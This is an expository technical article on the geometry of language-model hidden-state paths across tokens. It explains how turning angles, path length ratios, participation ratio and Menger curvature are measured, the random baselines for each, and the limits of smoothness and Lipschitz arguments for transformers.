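# The geometry of hidden-state trajectories as a language model reads a text token by token

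## How a text becomes a path of hidden states

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all large language models today are transformers, neural networks that turn each token into a list of numbers and revise those lists in a series of stages. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for reference, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses a list of 768 numbers for each token in a text.

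A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A text of a hundred tokens gives a hundred points, and joining them in token order makes a path. Researchers ask whether this path runs straight or turns, how many dimensions it takes up, and whether its shape is related to what the model predicts. The answers depend on exactly what the points are, so we first need to explain briefly how a transformer computes them.

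### From tokens to vectors

The model first looks up a stored vector for each token, called its embedding. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. (Models of the Llama family bring position in later, inside the attention step.) The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one position to another, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

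$$\tilde h_t = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_t, \qquad h_t^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_t + \text{feed-forward}(\tilde h_t)$$

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Its value at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$, written $h_t$ when the layer is clear.

Attention works with three shorter vectors that the model computes at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position $t$, the model takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at each position $j$, converts the results into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

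$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\,\text{value}_j$$

The limit $j \le t$ is the causal mask. It sets the weight on every later position to zero, so information flows only forward through the text.

After the last layer, the model multiplies $h_t$ by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for token $t+1$. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next, at every position of the text at once.

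### One point for each prefix

If each word in "The dog saw the other dog" is one token, attention at position 1 can draw only on "The", so $h_1$ depends only on that word at every layer. Attention at position 2 can draw on "The dog", at position 3 on "The dog saw", and so on to $h_6$, which depends on all six words. Adding layers doesn't change this, because each layer at position $t$ takes in only vectors from positions up to $t$, and each of those vectors depends only on tokens up to its own position. So each hidden state is a function of the prefix, the text up to and including its token.

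If we add a seventh word, "bark", the model computes a seventh point, and the first six stay exactly where they were. Pakniyat (2026) proves this for every layer and every earlier position in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*. If the sixth word had been "cat" instead, the two versions would have shared their first five points and separated at the sixth. At any one layer, the paths of all possible texts form a tree that branches wherever texts begin to differ.

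The two occurrences of "dog" start from the same embedding. A Llama-type model adds no position vector to it, so the path of raw embeddings returns at position 6 to the point it visited at position 2. The layers then make $h_2$ and $h_6$ different, because $h_2$ reflects "The dog" and $h_6$ reflects the whole sentence.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prefixes almost surely produce different final hidden states, given random initial weights, smooth components and a finite amount of ordinary training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. The theorem puts no lower bound on the distance between two states, so it does not determine the shape of the path.

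### Across tokens and across layers

GPT-2 small produces 72 hidden states for a six-token sentence. They form a grid of six positions by twelve layers, and there are two natural ways to draw a path through it.

The across-token trajectory is the sequence of hidden states $h_1, h_2, \ldots, h_6$ at one layer as the model reads the text. It has six points, five steps $v_t = h_{t+1} - h_t$, and four turning angles between successive steps. *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) adapts this definition from vision research, replacing video frames with tokens. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition, with states from the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2.

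The across-layer trajectory stays at one position and tracks how the model revises that token's representation from the first layer to the last, rather than following the text in reading order. Papers use the same terms for both kinds of trajectory. Pan and Woodard (2026), in *GeoLAN*, define a "token trajectory" as the course of one token through the layers, with the layer number as time. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, use the same turning-angle formula as Hosseini and Fedorenko and also call the result curvature, but they apply it to one token at three consecutive layers. Their model, BERT, also has no causal mask, so adding a word can change every existing hidden state.

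Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, average the hidden states of all tokens in a prompt at each layer, which erases the reading order, and then follow that average from layer to layer. They report a mean curvature of 0.71 to 0.83 radians (about 41 to 48 degrees) for reasoning and analogy prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 radians (about 15 to 18 degrees) for small changes of wording. These measurements may be sound, but they don't show whether a path bends as the model reads. When a paper describes "curvature" in a transformer, it helps to check first whether the path runs across layers or across tokens.

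### Why the path has no simple law of motion

Unlike a planet's orbit, a transformer's across-token path is not determined by the present state and a fixed rule alone, for two reasons.

When a language model reads a text, the writer, not the model, has chosen the next token, and that token determines where the path of hidden states goes next.

The other is in how the states are computed. Layer $\ell$ computes $h_{t+1}^{(\ell)}$ from the vectors of the layer below at positions 1 to $t+1$, not from $h_t^{(\ell)}$, the preceding point on the same path. When neighbouring points are similar, it is because they draw on many of the same lower-layer vectors and because neighbouring words belong to the same text. A hidden state at the last layer does not affect any later hidden state, because no later position attends to it.

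Later positions do use the keys and values of earlier ones. To avoid computing them again, software stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache, which grows with every token. Pakniyat shows that this cache, $X_t$, is an exact state of the system in the engineer's sense. Together with the new token $w_{t+1}$ it fixes everything that follows:

$$X_{t+1} = \varphi(X_t, w_{t+1})$$

In GPT-2 small, $h_t$ always holds 768 numbers, but the cache grows by 18,432 numbers with each token (12 layers × 12 heads × 2 vectors × 64 numbers) and holds over 18 million after a thousand tokens. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the transformer as a recurrent network whose state has no size limit. Some newer designs carry a state of fixed size. In the basic form of linear attention, as described in *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026), the model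 adds the product of each token's key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ to a single matrix, $S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\mathsf T} v_t$, and keeps no separate record of earlier positions.

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, tested how much the older part of the cache matters by restricting every layer of a trained twelve-layer transformer to the nearest 64 positions. The model's average loss, which is its mean surprisal, rose by 0.36 nats per token. This increase is considerably larger than the gains that separate the rival model designs in the same paper.

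If different prefixes always give different final states, then $h_t$ identifies the prefix, so in principle $h_t$ and the next token determine $h_{t+1}$. The comparison with a planet still fails, because the rule would have to recover the entire text from $h_t$ and run the model on it again, and it is not guaranteed to send nearby points to nearby points. Nikolaou and colleagues have an efficient method for recovering a text from the hidden states at all its positions, but leave recovery from the last state alone to future work. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, takes a more modest position that seems right. The computation depends on the history, but the states are still points in a space of fixed dimension, and we can measure how they are arranged.

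### Two jobs for one vector

The hidden state at position $t$ feeds the prediction of token $t+1$ and, below the last layer, also supplies the keys and values that later positions use. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) show in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* that both roles shape this vector during training. Part of the training signal at position $t$ comes from the model's error on token $t+1$, and the rest comes from errors on later tokens, which reach position $t$ only through its keys and values.

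They suspected that storing context competes with making the prediction, and tested this by adding an extra slot after each token so that each job had its own slot. The separated models had lower loss than standard ones at all five sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Extra computation explains some of the gain, since a variant with the same extra slots but no separation also beat the standard model, though by less.

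The hidden state $h_t$ may also contain preparations for particular later words. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguish two possibilities. In pre-caching, the model computes features at $t$ that don't help predict the next token but do help predict later ones. With "breadcrumbs", the features that help predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. They found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 the pre-cached features contribute less to the prediction of later tokens than the features that directly serve next-token prediction. Being able to guess several words ahead from a state is therefore weak evidence of planning, since successive predictions may need similar information.

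### Choices that change the path

"The" path of a text does not exist until an analyst has made several decisions, and papers make them differently.

The choice of layer matters most obviously, because the balance between memory and prediction shifts with depth. Kim trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover the previous token from a hidden state. In the standard transformer, the probe's loss rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so much of the information about the previous token disappears within two layers. Hosseini and Fedorenko compare all layers with the first one that includes context, while Anderson uses only the final layer, so their results reflect rather different mixtures of memory and prediction.

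A path can have one point per token or one per word. Tokenizers often split a rare word into several tokens, so an analyst who wants one point per word must either keep the state at the last token, which skips points on the path, or average the states of all the word's tokens, which creates a point that the model never produced. Hosseini and Fedorenko used tokens throughout, except where they compared turning angles with a word-based measure of surprisal.

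Normalisation, which is easier to overlook, rescales the model's vectors before each attention and feed-forward step, and an analyst can take the vectors before or after it. Pakniyat shows that GPT-2's layer normalisation, without its learned scale and shift, subtracts each vector's mean and projects the result onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, about 27.7 for 768 dimensions. If three successive states point the same way and have lengths 1, 2 and 4, they form a straight path before normalisation. Afterwards they are a single point, and the turning angle is undefined.

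The last choice concerns the first token, whose state in the middle layers is often enormous. These outliers, called massive activations, tend to coincide with attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested the vocabularies of seven models in first position and found that between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the tokens produced the spike. They attribute this to the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text, and that map steers it towards a direction that an early feed-forward network amplifies. In Llama 2 7B, the spike appears in the second of 32 layers and vanishes in the thirty-first. It does not require a special start marker. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026),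 in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, fed five random tokens to a small Llama model and found the spike on the first.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the length of the first token's vector jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If ordinary steps have length 1 and the first state has length 1,000, then the first step makes up about 99 percent of the path's total length in a ten-token sentence. A single direction will also dominate any measure of dimension based on variance. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues blocked the jump in Llama 3 8B, the apparent collapse of the states into one direction went away, which confirmed that the jump was the cause.

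The first token's spike affects turning angles less, because they ignore step length and only one of them depends on the first state. But a six-token sentence has only four turning angles, and the one that depends on the first state mostly reflects a direction that is the same for every text. Normalising the states shrinks the spike but does not solve this problem, since Sun and colleagues show that normalised spike states are nearly identical to one another. Many analysts would do better to drop the first token, though even that may not be enough, because full stops and line breaks sometimes spike as well. A spike in mid-sentence moves the path far out and then straight back at the next token, which the formula records as a turn of almost 180 degrees.

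## How the shape of the path is measured, and what random points would give

Researchers can't draw a path in 768 dimensions, so they summarise its shape in a few numbers. These are hard to interpret without a reference value. For example, a path through randomly chosen points turns by 120 degrees on average, so a path with a mean turn of 110 degrees is less crooked than a random one, even though 110 degrees is a sharp turn.

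### Six measures on a four-point path

Step length, $\lVert v_t\rVert$, is the distance a language model's hidden state moves from one token to the next. For example, if successive hidden states were the points (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8) in a plane, the steps between them would be (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4), with lengths 3, 4 and 5. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, average step length over three successive steps and call the result contextual distance.

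The turning angle compares the directions of two successive steps:

$$\theta_t = \arccos\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}$$

The first turn in the example is 90 degrees. The second has a cosine of 16/(4 × 5) = 0.8, which is an angle of 37 degrees. King and colleagues use the mean of the last three turns, which depends on five tokens.

The length-to-chord ratio divides the length of the whole path by the straight-line distance between its ends:

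$$R = \frac{\sum_t \lVert v_t\rVert}{\lVert h_T-h_1\rVert}$$

The example path has length 12 and its ends are 10 apart, so $R = 1.2$. A straight path has a ratio of 1.

Two more measures come from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. If the variances along those directions are $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, then the participation ratio and the elongation are

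$$PR = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}, \qquad E = 1-\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}$$

The participation ratio acts as a count of dimensions. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and $k$ if $k$ directions share it equally. In the example, the two variances are in the ratio 58.3 to 3.7, which gives $PR = 1.13$ and $E = 0.94$. The points lie nearly on a line, even though the path through them has a right-angled corner.

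Menger curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points. It equals $4K/(abc)$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the sides of the triangle the points form and $K$ is its area. The first three points form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 and area 6, so their Menger curvature is 24/60 = 0.4. The Menger curvature of the last three is 0.14.

If we double every coordinate, the step lengths double and the Menger curvatures halve, while the other four measures stay the same. If we visit the same four points in another order, the participation ratio and the elongation don't change, because they depend only on where the points are.

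The turning angle also compares only neighbouring steps, whereas the length-to-chord ratio depends on the whole path. In the across-layer paths that Di Sipio and colleagues measured in the large version of BERT, 527 of 2,300 turns were below 80 degrees and only 106 were above 100, so neighbouring steps pointed in similar directions more often than in opposing ones. Yet the mean length-to-chord ratio was 10.07, about twice the value for random directions, presumably because steps further apart tended to cancel.

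### Four meanings of curvature

Most papers on across-token paths use "curvature" to mean the turning angle, but some measure it differently. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) uses the cosine distance between successive steps, $1-\cos\theta$, which runs from 0 for a straight path to 2 for a reversal. It also has one point per word and rescales every dimension to equal variance within each story, so its angles differ from those of the original path. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), which has one point per conversation turn, defines "temporal curvature" as the cosine, so a high value means a straight path, contrary to what the name suggests. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) uses Menger curvature without rescaling the steps.

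The sign of "straightening" varies too. Hosseini and colleagues subtract the later layer's mean angle from the first layer's, so a positive number means the path has become straighter. Hosseini and Fedorenko subtract the other way round, so straightening appears as a negative change. Neither difference includes the starting angle, so a fall of 10 degrees could describe very different paths, such as one that goes from 120 to 110 degrees and one that goes from 70 to 60.

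### Random points turn by 120 degrees

If every hidden state were drawn independently from the same distribution, any three successive states would form a triangle, whose interior angles add up to 180 degrees. The three states would be interchangeable, so each interior angle would average 60 degrees. The path turns by 180 degrees minus the interior angle at the middle state, so the mean turning angle would be 120 degrees.

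This argument works in any number of dimensions and for any distribution, as long as the points don't coincide. It also applies to real hidden states if an analyst shuffles them. Averaged over all possible orders, any set of distinct points has a mean turning angle of exactly 120 degrees. (Shuffling the text is a different control. Hosseini and colleagues shuffle the tokens and run the model again, which produces new states that may still resemble their neighbours.)

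In two dimensions, individual turns vary widely around the mean, but in hundreds of dimensions nearly every turn can be close to 120 degrees. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) restates a 2005 theorem that explains why. Independent Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions have lengths close to $\sqrt d$ and lie about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so any three of them form a nearly equilateral triangle. A similar pattern appears with random grid points. According to *Counterintuitive patterns on angles and distances between lattice points* (2023), almost all triangles with one fixed corner and two random grid points in a high-dimensional cube are nearly isosceles, and nearly equilateral under a further condition on the fixed corner.

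The same result follows from the steps. Write $\sigma^2$ for the mean squared distance of the points from their average. The steps $h_{t+1}-h_t$ and $h_{t+2}-h_{t+1}$ share the point $h_{t+1}$, which enters one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. Their dot product is therefore $-\sigma^2$ on average, and each step has a mean squared length of $2\sigma^2$. The cosine is about

$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac12$$

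and the angle whose cosine is $-1/2$ is 120 degrees. If one point happens to lie far out in some direction, the path goes there and then comes back.

### Random steps turn by 90 degrees

In a random walk, the steps are independent but the points are not. Each new step is as likely to point along the previous one as against it, so the mean turning angle is 90 degrees. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the spread around that value. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ away from zero, which puts the angle about 2.9 degrees from 90 for $d = 384$. The same formula gives about 2.1 degrees for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.

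The angles scatter more for real hidden states, because a few directions hold much of the variance. For Gaussian steps that vary unevenly, the participation ratio of the steps replaces $d$ in this formula. If this ratio were 25, the typical deviation would be about 11 degrees, and a single turn of 80 degrees would be unremarkable.

There are two chance levels, 90 degrees for steps in random directions and 120 degrees for independent high-dimensional points, and a paper should make clear which one it means. Di Sipio and colleagues use the first, comparing their paths with random ones that keep the original step lengths but take random directions. This makes sense across layers, since each layer adds a step to the vector it receives. Across tokens, the model doesn't compute $h_{t+1}$ by adding a step to $h_t$, so independent points are at least as natural a baseline. Di Sipio and colleagues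 count turns above 100 degrees as sharp, so a path through independent high-dimensional points would consist almost entirely of sharp turns. King and colleagues describe the curvature of early layers as "near the chance level", which fits 120 degrees much better than 90.

### Similar points do not make a straight path

It is tempting to think that a path must be smooth if its points are close together. But suppose that each hidden state is a fixed vector for the context plus independent noise for the current token:

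$$h_t = c + e_t$$

The context vector $c$ cancels in every step, since $v_t = e_{t+1}-e_t$. The steps are therefore the same as for independent points around zero, and the mean turning angle is again 120 degrees. If $c$ has length 10 and the noise $e_t$ has length 1, the cosine similarity between any two states is about 0.99. The states all point in nearly the same direction, but the path through them turns as sharply as a path through random points.

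Massive activations at certain tokens don't cancel, and their effect on the mean turn depends on where they occur. In the middle of an otherwise random path, the path nearly reverses at the spike, but the turns just before and after it fall to about 90 degrees, so the three still average 120. A spike on the first token affects only one turn, which falls from 120 to about 90 degrees and lowers the mean for a six-token sentence to 112.5. If a later layer has a first-token spike and the first layer doesn't, comparing the two will show 7.5 degrees of straightening unrelated to the rest of the sentence.

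### From autocorrelation to the turning angle

Neighbouring hidden states are seldom independent. Autocorrelation measures how similar they are at a given distance along the text. Let $\mu$ be the average state, and define the autocorrelation at lag $k$ as

$$r_k = \frac{\mathbb E[(h_t-\mu)\cdot(h_{t+k}-\mu)]}{\mathbb E\lVert h_t-\mu\rVert^2}$$

where $\mathbb E$ means an average over positions or texts. We also assume that the sequence is stationary, so that its mean, variance and autocorrelations are the same everywhere in the text. Multiplying out the two steps gives

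$$\mathbb E[v_t\cdot v_{t+1}] = \sigma^2(2r_1-1-r_2), \qquad \mathbb E\lVert v_t\rVert^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-r_1)$$

and hence

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{2r_1-1-r_2}{2(1-r_1)}$$

This is an approximation because it divides one average by another. It is good when step lengths are roughly equal and individual cosines don't scatter much, as in a high-dimensional space with evenly spread variance. A rearrangement shows more clearly what the formula means:

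$$\cos\theta \approx -\frac12+\frac{r_1-r_2}{2(1-r_1)}$$

The path turns by less than 120 degrees between steps only if neighbouring states are more alike than states two tokens apart, so a high similarity between neighbours ($r_1$) is not enough by itself.

| Lag-one autocorrelation $r_1$ | Lag-two autocorrelation $r_2$ | Cosine | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 120° |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.50 | 120° |
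| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 104° |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.05 | 93° |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 139° |

In the third and fourth rows, the correlation shrinks by a constant factor with each token. When this factor is positive, the formula reduces to $\cos\theta \approx -(1-r_1)/2$, so the angle is between 90 and 120 degrees however strong the correlation is. In the last row, the path alternates, and each state resembles the one two places back more than the one immediately before it.

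The formula gives the same answer whether or not the analyst subtracts $\mu$, because a shared offset raises both autocorrelations towards 1 but shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

Stationarity also limits how straight a path can be. The three correlations among three successive states must be consistent with one another, which requires $r_2 \ge 2r_1^2-1$. Substituting this into the formula shows that the cosine can't exceed $r_1$. With $r_1 = 0.9$, the smallest possible angle is about 26 degrees. A perfectly straight path would leave any bounded region, and its average position would keep changing.

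In forecasting, statisticians often replace a one-dimensional series with its differences to remove a trend, just as the turning angle replaces states with steps. Nau (2014), in *Introduction to ARIMA models*, warns that a series differenced once too often will show very strong negative autocorrelation, and advises against differencing a series whose lag-one autocorrelation is already zero or negative. The cosine of $-1/2$ for independent points likewise comes from taking differences, and the points themselves have no tendency to alternate.

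### A straight drift can look like a random walk

The formula doesn't cover paths with a steady trend, but these are easy to work out separately. Suppose that the context moves in a perfectly straight line by a distance $a$ per token, and that each token adds independent noise with mean squared length $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{a^2-\sigma^2}{a^2+2\sigma^2}$$

If the noise is as large as the drift, so that $\sigma = a$, the cosine is zero and the path turns by 90 degrees. The turning angle can't distinguish this path from a random walk, although only this path has a perfectly straight component.

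The length-to-chord ratio $R$ can distinguish a random walk from the noisy drift if the text is long enough. After $N$ steps of equal length, a random walk is typically $\sqrt N$ step lengths from its starting point, so $R$ is about $\sqrt N$, or 10 after a hundred steps. For the noisy drift, $R$ levels off at about 1.7.

The random paths that Di Sipio and colleagues generated fit the square-root rule fairly well. Their models had 6, 12 or 24 layer steps, for which the rule gives 2.4, 3.5 and 4.9. Most of the simulated averages were slightly lower, between 2.3 and 2.4 for the 6-step models and between 4.5 and 4.8 for the 24-step models. The difference arises because the steps are unequal, and a few long ones account for most of both the length and the chord. In one 12-step model the average was only 2.63. For independent points $R$ is much larger, about $N$, because the ends of the path are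 no further apart than any two neighbours.

The measures of dimension need baselines as well. Hosseini and colleagues apply the participation ratio and elongation to paths of seven tokens. Seven points can span at most six dimensions, whatever the size of the model, and independent points in a high-dimensional space come close to using all six equally. A seven-point random walk has a participation ratio of only about 2.3. For a random walk of $n$ points with equal variance in very many dimensions, the value is

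$$PR \approx \frac{5(n^2-1)}{2n^2+7}$$

which never exceeds 2.5. The walk is free to move in thousands of dimensions, but its slow wandering accounts for most of the variance, and the first few principal components capture that. A low participation ratio is therefore weak evidence that a model confines its states to a low-dimensional surface.

| Measure, for seven points in very many dimensions | Straight line with equal steps | Random walk | Independent points |
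|---|---|---|---|
| Mean turning angle | 0° | 90° | 120° |
| Cosine between successive steps | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Length-to-chord ratio | 1 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 2.3 | 6 |
| Elongation | 1 | 0.74 | 0 |

All five measures move in the "straighter" direction from right to left, but their agreement is weaker evidence of straightening than it seems. If more context makes neighbouring states more alike than distant ones, the turning angle, participation ratio and elongation can all change together without any path becoming close to a line.

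### Repeating the last step only helps below 60 degrees

The interest in straight paths comes largely from the idea that a straight path is easy to continue. Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest that a model could predict its next internal state by linear extrapolation. In its simplest form, this means repeating the last step. The guess for $h_{t+2}$ is $h_{t+1}+v_t$, and its squared error is

$$\lVert v_{t+1}-v_t\rVert^2 = \lVert v_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lVert v_t\rVert^2-2\,v_t\cdot v_{t+1}$$

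An even simpler guess is that the state won't move at all, which has a squared error of $\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert^2$. Repeating the last step is better only if

$$\cos\theta_t > \frac{\lVert v_t\rVert}{2\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}$$

If the steps are equal in length, the cosine must exceed 1/2, so the turning angle must be below 60 degrees. If the next step is twice as long as the last one, the angle only has to be below about 76 degrees.

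Predicting that the next state will equal the current one always gives an error of 1, in units of one squared step. Predicting that the last step will repeat gives an error of 3 when the angle between steps is 120 degrees, 2 at 90 and 1 at 60. Straightening the path from 120 to 110 degrees reduces that error from 3 to about 2.7, which is still far worse than predicting no movement. The angles that Hosseini and Fedorenko plot for GPT-2 XL are mostly above 100 degrees.

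A forecaster could also repeat only part of the last step. With equal step lengths the best fraction is $\cos\theta$, and the squared error falls to $1-\cos^2\theta$. At 90 degrees the best fraction is zero, so the last step is of no use. At 120 degrees it is $-1/2$, so the last step is useful, but the forecaster has to go halfway back along it, to the midpoint of the last two states. This makes sense for independent points, because the best guess for the next point is the average of the distribution, and the midpoint of two points estimates that average better than one point does.

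These results concern one prediction rule, applied to the whole hidden state. Even when the turning angle is over 60 degrees, a model could use a longer history, or extrapolate only along a few directions in which the path is much straighter, as in the noisy drift above. But a turning angle that large is, by itself, poor evidence for extrapolation.

### Menger curvature on unit steps repeats the turning angle

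Hosseini and colleagues include Menger curvature as a complementary check on the turning angle. Before computing it, they rescale each step to length 1, so that two sides of the triangle are $a = b = 1$. If the path turns by $\theta$, the third side is $c = 2\cos(\theta/2)$ and the area is $K = \tfrac12\sin\theta$. The curvature is then

$$\kappa = \frac{4K}{abc} = \frac{2\sin\theta}{2\cos(\theta/2)} = 2\sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

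For a single triple of tokens, Menger curvature on unit steps is therefore the turning angle on another scale. It is 0 for a straight path, 1.41 for a 90-degree turn and 1.73 for a 120-degree turn, and it approaches 2 as the turn nears a full reversal.

The mean turning angle and the mean Menger curvature can differ slightly over several turns, because the sine is not linear. Two turns of 120 degrees have a mean Menger curvature of 1.73. A turn of 60 degrees and one just short of 180 have almost the same mean angle, but a mean Menger curvature of about 1.5. The gap was larger in Hosseini and colleagues' comparison of short and long contexts, where the conditions differed by 0.75 standard deviations in turning angle and 1.39 in Menger curvature. Either the turns were very uneven or the two calculations differed in some way that the formulas don't show.

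Their scale for Menger straightening, where 0 means random and 2 means collinear, is also hard to reconcile with the definition, which is the first layer's curvature minus the later layer's. Straightening could reach 2 only if the path reversed direction at every token in the first layer and were straight in the later one. If the path turns by 120 degrees at every token in the first layer, the maximum is 1.73.

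Menger curvature on steps of their original length, as in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, depends on the size of the steps as well as the angle. It equals $2\sin\theta/c$, where $c$ is the distance between the two outer points. It is zero whenever the three points lie on one line, so a path that goes out 10 units and comes straight back 9 has the same curvature as a path that never turns.

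## What smoothness can mean for a path made of separate points

A smooth curve can pass through any finite list of points. For a text of $T$ tokens, one polynomial of degree at most $T-1$ for each coordinate is enough to pass through every hidden state, whatever order the states are in. The smoothness of a drawn curve is therefore not evidence about the model. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) plots token-by-token paths as smooth curves, but uses the interpolation only for display and does all its calculations on the original points.

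The way language models learn doesn't settle the matter either. As *ControlJEPA* (2026) points out, training a model to predict the next token puts no explicit constraint on the shape of the path. Researchers have to find out by measurement whether it is smooth, and for that they need a definition that a path could fail to meet. There are three candidates:

- Continuity of the network: a small enough change to an input vector makes only a small change to the hidden states.
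- Closeness of successive states: the steps are short compared with the spread of all the states.
- Continuous time: the hidden states are samples of a function that has a value at every moment, between tokens as well as at them.

### Continuity of the network

The usual way to put a number on continuity is the Lipschitz constant. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number $K$ such that

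$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert \le K\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs, and the smallest such $K$ is its Lipschitz constant. The function $\tanh x$ has a constant of 1. The function $e^x$ has none, because its slope grows without limit.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that attention has no Lipschitz constant either if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. To follow their argument in a simple case, suppose that each position holds a single number, that position $i$ gives position $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{x_i x_j}$, and that the output at position $i$ is the weighted average of all the inputs. If $x_i = 0$, all the weights are equal. A tiny change to $x_i$ makes them unequal, and the output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the inputs plus $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of positions. For the inputs 0, 10 and −10 the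 rate is 67, and for 0, 100 and −100 it is 6,667. Because the variance can be arbitrarily large, no single $K$ bounds the rate for all inputs.

The problem comes from multiplying inputs by one another, not from softmax, the function that turns scores into weights. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 and reports measured values of up to 0.4999 on GPT-2's attention scores.

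In practice, a model's inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length allow only finitely many inputs. Normalisation also keeps the vectors that enter attention within a fixed radius. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) showed that attention on bounded inputs is Lipschitz continuous, with or without the causal mask. For a fixed radius, the Lipschitz constant grows no faster than the square root of the text length $n$. On passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news stories, they mostly measured slower growth, close to $n^{1/4}$, so a text 16 times as long would double the constant. In the pretrained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because longer inputs also had larger vectors.

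Later work has refined these results but still needs a bound on the inputs. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a tighter local bound that depends on how attention is spread over the positions, and tests it on an image model. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still lists only local bounds for standard attention.

The bounds for a whole transformer are far looser than those for one attention layer. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained models with 145 million parameters while limiting their weights. A model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached an accuracy of 21 percent on internet text, while an unconstrained model reached 39.4 percent. To match the unconstrained model, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. A bound that large rules out nothing that anyone could observe,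 but it doesn't mean that the model is wildly unstable, because it combines the worst cases of all the components. The model's largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model.

Transformers are smoother than the word "continuous" suggests. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with common smooth activation functions, the final hidden state is a real-analytic function of the input embeddings, so it has derivatives of every order. This leaves open whether the function's smoothness has any bearing on the path of hidden states.

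### The next token is a jump

Each token has its own embedding, so the input vector jumps from one embedding to another as the model reads, without passing through the points between them.

A model behaves sensibly at points between token embeddings. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B mixtures of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas". When they asked whether the mixture was red, the answer moved smoothly between "yes" and "no" as the proportions changed. When they asked for its most common colour, the model answered "green" for some of the mixtures. The network is continuous between the two words, but ordinary text never contains such mixtures.

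The Lipschitz inequality also doesn't directly apply to steps on the across-token path. It limits how far the state at one position can move when the input changes, but each step goes between the states at two positions, whose prefixes differ in length and usually end in different tokens.

A more basic problem is that any function on a finite set of inputs is Lipschitz continuous, because we can take $K$ to be the largest distance between two outputs divided by the smallest distance between two different inputs. The texts that a model can read form a finite set, so even a lookup table that assigned an unrelated random vector to every prefix would be Lipschitz continuous, although its paths would turn by about 120 degrees at every token. On real text, only the size of $K$ could be informative, and the known bounds for whole models are too loose for that.

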